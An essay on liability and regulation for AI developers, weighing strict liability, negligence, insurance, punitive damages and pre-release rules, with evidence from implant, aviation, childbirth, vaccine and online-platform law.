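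The thief who opened the warehouse doors fits this pattern well. He probably cannot pay for the stock, and he would prefer a model without safeguards. If the developer has to cover the losses he cannot pay for, it will want safeguards.

But the recommendation works less well for a general-purpose model, because Hay and Spier assume that only buyers benefit from the product. Suppose criminals can pay a tenth of the damage in the coding example and the developer pays the rest. The developer adds the safeguards but still drops the feature, because dropping it saves 7.2 in damages and costs only 6 in profit. Making the developer pay the shortfall only when it has been careless would avoid this.

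Hay and Spier also found that when buyers differ from one another, their rule can do worse than making only buyers liable. If the developer raises everyone's subscription by $2 a month to cover the damage, some honest students will cancel, but a thief who expects to steal a vanload of stock will keep paying.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks strict liability should be the main way of governing the most capable AI systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where strict liability already applies. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he says the two main weaknesses in current American law are that victims must prove negligence and that courts too rarely award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, usually for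 malicious or reckless conduct.

Ramakrishnan's argument draws on a distinction that the economist Steven Shavell made in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. If the driver is careful, no jury will hold him liable for choosing the longer route, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Strict liability would make him weigh that risk against the scenery.

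A developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to release a model at all. Suppose a specialized version of the coding model is worth 4 to society, including 3 in profit for the developer, but criminals would still do 10 in damage with it after every reasonable safeguard. The developer would not release it under strict liability. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it, earn 3 and leave society 6 worse off, unless a court held that the release itself was careless. Weil argues that negligence law imposes no liability for AI harms that current science could not have predicted or prevented, because no reasonable precaution was missing.

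Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find that releasing a model was negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge wrote in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer that knew it could not control its model and released it anyway.

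He is probably right about a model that is plainly too dangerous. The specialized version is harder, because a jury would have to recognize that it was worth 4 and caused 10 in damage, and that is much more difficult than noticing that the developer skipped a test. Judges sometimes dismiss such claims because courts are badly placed to decide them.

### Benefits that the developer doesn't receive

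Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns dual use. A company that pays for all the harm it does but receives only part of the benefit it creates will hold back too much. One of his examples is a chatbot that helps doctors with difficult diagnoses. If it makes a reasonable suggestion that turns out to be wrong and the patient dies, strict liability would make the developer pay. The developer might then withdraw a tool that saves many more patients than it harms. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

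Shavell and Weil's answer is that governments should make companies pay for the harm and separately subsidize the benefits. In the coding example, any payment above 2 that depended on keeping the feature would persuade the developer to keep it. A general subsidy of any size would fail because the developer would collect it whether or not it kept the feature. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about individual answers. A developer that expects to pay for every misuse of a piece of code will train its model to refuse the request, even if most of the people asking are honest. No government agency could work out the right subsidy for each kind of request.

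Legislators could limit strict liability to models with exceptionally dangerous abilities, which would spare the diagnosis tool. Ramakrishnan thinks this line would be hard to draw. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own would qualify, but he asks whether a system that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to compare risks and benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases. He adds that once many models can find such flaws, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers.

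A statutory list of abilities could still be useful because developers could read it before release, though it would be cruder than a jury's judgment.

### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

All of this assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose it has assets of $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance that criminals will use its model in an attack that does $50 billion in damage. A further precaution costing $8 million would cut that chance to 0.4%. Society's expected loss would fall from $500 million to $200 million, a saving far greater than the cost of the precaution.

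The developer's incentives are different because it cannot lose more than the 1,000 it has. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts its expected loss from 10 to 4. That saves it 6, which is less than the precaution costs, so it does not buy it. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing even if the attack happens, so the precaution cuts its expected loss from 10 to zero and is worth buying.

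Ramakrishnan uses this effect to argue for negligence. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release its model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and could cost $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the company's lawyers can tell its executives that better precautions might save the business in court.

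The advantage is small. If the precaution in the first example cost 12, the developer would skip it under negligence too, although taking it would still gain society 300.

One of Weil's two proposed remedies is compulsory insurance. The announcement of his talk at Harvard College (2026) describes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous abilities. If a developer had to insure against the full 50,000, an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least 500 without the precaution and about 200 with it, so the developer would buy the precaution. But insurers may be unable to cover a loss that large or to price a disaster that has never happened.

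For risks that nobody can insure, Weil would use punitive damages. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a court would award them when an AI system did fairly little harm but could easily have done much more. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a water company's controls, and staff stop them before they can poison a city. The damage is only 2, but the court would also make the developer pay for the disaster that nearly happened.

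This could work because near misses are more common than disasters. If there is a 10% chance of a near miss and a court could take everything the developer has, its expected loss from near misses is 100, ten times its expected loss from the disaster itself. A precaution that cut the chance of a near miss to 4% would save it 60. But a developer might find a cheap way to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing the award on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one, so that a developer gains most from precautions that reduce both.

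Judges would be basing very large awards on a disaster that did not happen, and most would be reluctant to do that without a statute. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) suggests that legislators announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case and put part of the money into an AI safety fund. The announcement matters because a developer cannot respond in advance to a rule that a court invents after the harm.

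### Why a developer might prefer not to test

In the coding example the developer already knew the risks, but in practice it would have to pay to discover them. Suppose a hidden flaw would let criminals do 40 in damage. Finding it would cost 1 and repairing it another 8. If the developer doesn't test, its victims have a 10% chance of proving their case, so it expects to pay 4. If it tests, the results will be in its files, and ignoring them would make it very likely to lose in court, so it will have to pay for the repair, bringing its total cost to 9. Not testing is cheaper for the developer, so society loses 40 that could have been prevented for 9.

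Ramakrishnan calls this tendency perverse. A company's research into its own dangers can help victims prove that its product injured them. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. American AI developers face much lighter requirements, and far more of what is known about their products is known only inside the companies.

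Strict liability would remove one reason for avoiding research, because victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness. But they would still have to show that the model caused the harm, so a developer would still gain by not finding out whether it did. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between hosting a model, which produces records of what each user did, and publishing its weights. After a cyberattack, victims will find it much harder to trace the attack to a downloaded copy. The developer therefore has a reason to publish under either rule, but under strict liability it doesn't have to worry that a jury will find publishing the weights careless.

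Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could reduce the problem by making a developer pay extra damages if it failed to look for or disclose a harm, hire independent evaluators, or use a precaution that a comparable developer already used. After a catastrophe, they could also make its directors and executives personally liable for some of these failures. In the testing example, tripling the damages for a developer that did not look for the flaw would raise the expected cost of ignorance from 4 to 12, making testing cheaper. Even so, he doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive.

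### The case for rules before release

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and that officials or independent experts must be able to check their work before anyone is hurt. A required test does not depend on a victim winning in court or on the developer having enough money. In the two examples above, a regulator could order the precaution costing 8 and the test costing 1.

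Another reason he gives is that liability can make a developer in trouble more reckless. Suppose a company learns that its model has caused a disaster it can't pay for. It might rush out an even riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it faces bankruptcy anyway.

Regulators make mistakes too. An official who understood the damage done by the dual-use feature but not its benefits might ban it, leaving society 10 worse off instead of 12 better off. A regulator usually applies one rule to every developer, so its mistakes affect more developers than a jury's. Ramakrishnan's proposals range from mandatory disclosure of tests to supervising developers as closely as nuclear plants, and the stricter ones carry a greater risk of a serious mistake.

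In September 2024 he wrote that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared in AI models, but he now says that they are appearing. In August 2024, Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* objected to the idea that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil agrees that liability has limits and needs other policies beside it, so the two now disagree mainly about whether liability or regulation should play the larger role.

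### Regulating the developer or the companies that build on its model

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak minimum safety standard can make products less safe if regulators apply it to the wrong company.

In one economic model, a developer improves a system's safety and then a specialist company improves it further for a particular use. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. Customers pay more for safer products, and the two companies agree on how to divide the revenue before either spends anything. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If they split the revenue equally, each improves safety by 0.25, for a final level of 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19.

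Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule still makes it less safe, because the developer can now spend nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to about 0.245, and the specialist's falls almost to zero. With an equal split, the same equations imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut it from 0.5 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire however the two companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

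Setting minimum safety levels for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the final safety level doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have wanted this arrangement even without a law, but neither could trust the other to spend the money. This may explain why some developers ask for regulation.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different result with a more detailed model. In it, a developer sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation, but the developer does not. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies can then do more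 safety training themselves.

The developer may spend too little because it receives only part of the value of its work. Suppose safety training would cost it 8 and save each of ten agencies 2. The total benefit is 20, but if the developer recovers only 30% of that through higher fees, it gets 6 and skips the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it jointly, but each negotiates alone. They tend to spend more on their own safety training than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals.

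In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety, whether it applies to the developer or the agencies. A very strict standard may drive the developer out of the market or lead agencies to stop using the AI model.

Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their simpler costs and different modeling of competition and bargaining. The order of events also seems to matter. Laufer's developer agrees on its share of the revenue before doing any safety work, so it can cut back and leave the specialist to pay. Tsoy's developer negotiates after doing the work, and if it has cut back, the agencies will pay it less because they know they will have to spend more to meet the standard.

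A bank that tests a model for months before signing a contract is more like one of Tsoy's agencies. A small business that accepts a developer's published prices can't bargain, so a weak rule for such businesses alone could be riskier. Andrew Ng's proposal to attach liability only to applications would put the burden on the specialist, while the European Union regulates both companies.

Tsoy also considers a law that moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer. If the parties negotiate both the fee and the agency's safety spending, neither safety nor profits change, because the developer raises its fees to cover what it now owes. Adding new liability makes preventing accidents more valuable but leaves every company with less profit to spend on preventing them. Safety improves if the companies can prevent most of the accidents at a reasonable cost.

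How liability is split between developers and deployers seems to matter less than lawyers assume, as long as both can pay and have a contract with each other. The split does matter if the deployer is nearly bankrupt, because moving liability to the developer means a solvent company has to pay. It may also matter for open-weight developers, who may have no fee they can raise to cover their liability and may not know that the deployer exists.

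Neither model includes a victim like the warehouse owner. Laufer's customers pay for safety, and Tsoy's agencies lose money when their chatbots fail. Tsoy counts refusing to help with misconduct as a kind of safety, but a travel agency has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help someone break into a warehouse, unless the law makes the agency or the developer pay for the break-in. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes, which are the main reason Ramakrishnan wants rules before release.

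## What happened when liability changed in other industries

The economic models make assumptions about how companies and their customers react to liability. Economists can test these assumptions with natural experiments, in which a law or a wave of lawsuits changes liability for one group but not for a similar one. They measure both groups before and after the change and attribute the difference in their trends to liability. This method is reliable only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the change.

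### Medical implants: suppliers that stopped selling

In the 1980s a company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars from the joints in total. Surgeons found that the joints were breaking up and that patients were losing bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990 facing a large number of lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

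*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) traces what happened next. DuPont had long told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they must rely on their own medical judgment. The component rule, which protects suppliers of sound parts, also favored DuPont. It still had to pay to defend itself, so it stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants were a tiny part of their business, so leaving cost them almost nothing. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers also lost suppliers, although they had nothing to do with the jaw joints.

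Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad, so the loss of suppliers was probably an important cause. The suppliers' own polymer research did not slow. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but that figure does not fully count the injuries some of them might have caused.

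They say the same thing could happen in AI, because large companies supply a general-purpose input to small firms that would go bankrupt if they had to pay for a serious injury. Suppose a startup pays a developer $3,000 a year to run a counseling app on its model. If one death could bring a lawsuit that costs millions to defend, the developer might ban all counseling apps, including those from careful startups, rather than find out which ones are safe.

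The parallel is weaker for a hosted model, because DuPont could not watch how its polymer behaved inside a patient or correct it afterward. A developer can do both, so it has an alternative to leaving the market. A ban may be the right decision if the model handles suicidal users badly.

Liability does not always discourage invention, either. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, apparently because doctors then had less reason to buy safer devices. Their more recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits over a type of device, even companies that had not been sued introduced fewer new products of that type. Their patenting did not slow, and other types of device were unaffected. By analogy, the lawsuits against OpenAI might delay new companion chatbots from its competitors without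 reducing research.

### The 1998 shield for suppliers

Congress responded to the shortage with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. In most cases, an injured patient must sue the implant's manufacturer rather than the supplier of its materials. A court must dismiss the supplier early unless the supplier also made or sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the agreed specifications. Until the court rules on dismissal, the patient can demand very little evidence from the supplier.

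Careless suppliers can still be liable under the act. After a patient wins against the manufacturer, the court can bring the supplier back into the case if the evidence shows that its negligence caused the injury and the patient probably can't collect the full amount from anyone else. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level, relative to other devices, within four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence that the act helped, because implant makers had also found new materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs.

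A similar law for AI would have an advantage over the 2005 gun statute, because it would end weak cases early and still leave a negligent developer responsible. But a patient can usually identify the company that made the implant, while the warehouse owner may never find the thief, so the owner would need a way to sue the developer directly. The law would also need to loosen its limit on evidence, which would do more harm in AI cases than in implant cases. Proof that a developer skipped a test is usually in its own files, and the warehouse owner could not show negligence without seeing them.

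### Small aircraft: when users bear the risk

Small planes last for decades, and until 1994 their makers could face lawsuits over any plane they had ever built. By then Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended the makers' liability once a plane was 18 years old, and the industry recovered.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study pilots and owners. A maker can do little to redesign a plane when it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age must come mostly from the people who fly and maintain it. Using records from 1982 to 2003, they found that losing the right to sue reduced the chance of an accident by about 11 percent. The result was nearly the same for only the planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When they reran the analysis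 as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests that age alone did not cause it. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes also showed a fall, but it was not statistically significant.

Owners retired some old planes sooner and flew the others less at night, when crashes are deadlier. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. In the published version of the study, Tabarrok estimated that accidents fell by 13.6 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). There is less data on flying habits than on accidents because the survey of flying hours covers only two years after the law.

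The study supports making users responsible for harm they suffer themselves. For example, a company that lets a coding agent work on its own network may keep better backups if it can't sue the developer over deleted files. A malicious user, however, harms other people. The thief has no stake in the warehouse's frozen stock, so making him solely responsible will not make him more careful unless he expects to be caught.

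Helland and Tabarrok compared planes whose designs had been settled decades earlier, so their study also could not show whether makers would design new planes less carefully with less liability, which is the question that matters most for safety before release. The law kept makers liable for a plane's first 18 years, which probably preserved most of their reason to design it well.

Liability may have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. People kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Similarly, if liability made hosted AI models expensive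 or overcautious, some customers might switch to older open-weight models with weaker safeguards and no monitoring.

### Childbirth: dividing damages by fault

When a doctor and a hospital both contribute to an injury, the traditional rule lets the patient collect the full damages from either. Lawyers call this joint and several liability, or the "deep pockets" rule. Many American states have limited it, often by applying it only to defendants who bear at least half the blame. Some have also capped damages for pain and suffering.

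*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) compares births in states that changed these rules between 1989 and 2001. Most of the changes covered all kinds of injury lawsuits, so legislators were probably not reacting to events in maternity wards. Courts struck down some reforms, which let Currie and MacLeod study the effect of removing a rule as well as adding one.

| Change in the law | Preventable complications | Cesarean sections |
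|---|---|---|
| Limiting the deep-pockets rule | Fell 13% | Fell about 7% |
| Capping damages for pain and suffering | Rose 6% | Rose about 5% |

Neither change affected complications that a doctor cannot prevent, such as a breech birth, so the results are more likely to reflect doctors' care. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors have more reason to be careful when they can no longer rely on the hospital to pay, and less reason when a cap limits what they might owe. Doctors also earn about twice as much for a cesarean section as for an ordinary birth, so those who worry less about lawsuits may perform more of them. The reforms had no measurable effect on the babies' health scores at birth.

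However, Yang, Studdert and Subramanian's later study, *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (2012), found no link between bad birth outcomes and either liability reforms or the price of doctors' insurance. They concluded that fear of lawsuits may lead to more precautions than are worthwhile, and that limiting liability would probably do little harm. The insurance result is less surprising given Currie and MacLeod's point that insurers set premiums by specialty and area rather than by a doctor's own record, so a careful doctor pays as much as a careless one. The result on reforms is harder to reconcile with Currie and MacLeod's findings.

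If Currie and MacLeod are right, their finding supports dividing damages by fault between a developer and a deployer that can both pay. The university that fine-tuned its counseling chatbot badly would then have a reason to test it. But the finding does not support dividing damages between a developer and a criminal. A jury would probably assign most of the blame to the thief, who can't pay, and so reduce what the developer owes. The childbirth study did not test that problem, because the doctor and the hospital could both pay their shares.

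Weil's proposal to make AI developers buy insurance would do little for safety if insurers charged every developer the same premium, as they do for doctors in the same specialty and area. Doctors still dislike being sued, partly because any payment to settle a malpractice claim is recorded in a national database that hospitals can search. A public record of similar payments by AI developers might influence them even if their insurance premiums did not.

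### Vaccines: a compensation fund instead of lawsuits

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents brought 4 lawsuits over it in 1980 and 73 in 1984, according to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023). By 1986 only two companies made DTP vaccine for the American market, and only one made polio vaccine.

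Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Families apply to a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injuries from covered vaccines without requiring proof of negligence. Manufacturers are immune from lawsuits over unavoidable injuries but not from every claim. The fund has compensated just over 10,000 claims for the more than five billion doses given between 2006 and 2023, according to *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths*.

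The vaccine maker Lederle cut its price for a dose of DTP from $11.40 in 1986 to $5.41, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, which reported that the company credited the fund and the fall in lawsuits. Even with a tax of $4.56 a dose, customers paid less than before. Lederle had an interest in praising a law that protected it, but the price cut is good evidence that liability had been expensive.

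Kim and colleagues tested the effect on supply using data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. Production of the four types covered by the 1986 law rose relative to the others. But production of hepatitis B and flu vaccines rose three to six times as much when Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began to pay for them. Only the Medicare payments led companies to develop more vaccines. These results rest on a few vaccines in each group, so the exact ratio is less certain than the direction.

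The number of vaccine manufacturers also did not return to its earlier level after the 1986 law. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, report that the United States had 26 licensed manufacturers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. They attribute many departures to high fixed costs and fierce competition, which usually leave one or a few makers of each vaccine. Stricter regulation, greater liability and more government purchasing all came after the mid-1960s, so Danzon and Pereira could not measure the effect of each separately. This weakens the common claim that lawsuits drove companies out, which is part of Ramakrishnan's argument against strict liability for AI.

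A similar fund for AI could help victims who cannot prove that a developer was careless. The warehouse owner would still have to show that the thief had used a model, which is much harder than showing that a child received a vaccine. A flat tax would also give developers no reason to improve their safeguards, since careful and careless developers would pay the same rate. The vaccine tax at first ranged from six cents to $4.56 a dose, and an AI fund could charge more for models that do badly in misuse tests.

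Immunity is also less risky for vaccines than for AI models, because vaccine makers still need government approval to sell their products. Kim and colleagues' result on Medicare suggests that governments could instead buy only models that pass demanding safety tests. That would reward safety work directly rather than relying on immunity to encourage it.

### Online platforms after the 2018 law

Unlike these studies, a change to Section 230 does involve users who mean harm. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018 (FOSTA) removed part of online platforms' immunity in sex-trafficking cases and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Days after the Senate passed it, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its personals section, saying that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Like DuPont, it gave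 up a small part of its business rather than sort dangerous customers from harmless ones, so people looking for a date lost the service too.

GAO reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the new crime created by FOSTA only once, partly because older laws worked well for them. It also found that gathering evidence had become harder as sites moved abroad and the commercial sex trade spread to social media. These changes are difficult to attribute to FOSTA alone, because the FBI had seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, five days before the president signed the law.

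For AI, the main concern is where malicious users go next. A swindler who loses access to a hosted chatbot may switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, and the police then lose the records that the developer could have given them. Developers therefore have a reason to report serious cases as well as close accounts.

### What the studies cannot measure

Researchers could study old planes because the planes stayed the same while the law changed. A chatbot answers users differently, and its developer may update it many times a year. If fewer people used it for fraud after a new law, a researcher would struggle to tell whether the developer had improved its safeguards, users had changed their requests, or a new version happened to detect lies better.

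Comparison groups will also be hard to find. Currie and MacLeod could compare hospitals in different states, but a handful of companies sell the same few models across the country, so a law in California may change what people in Texas receive. Europe offers a possible test, because its new Product Liability Directive applies only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Researchers could compare models released shortly before and after that date, much as Helland and Tabarrok compared planes just under and just over 18 years old. But newer models tend to be more capable, and companies can choose their release dates.

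Rare disasters are harder still to study. Helland and Tabarrok could detect an 11 percent fall because American small planes had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone. Suppose criminals would use AI to cause a catastrophe once every 50 years on average, and a good liability rule would cut that to once every 100 years. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 82 percent without the rule and 90 percent with it, so researchers could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the rule worked. They would have to count something more common, such as failed attacks or the share of dangerous requests that a model answers in testing. Those measures are useful only if they rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. Weil faces the same difficulty in basing punitive damages on near misses.
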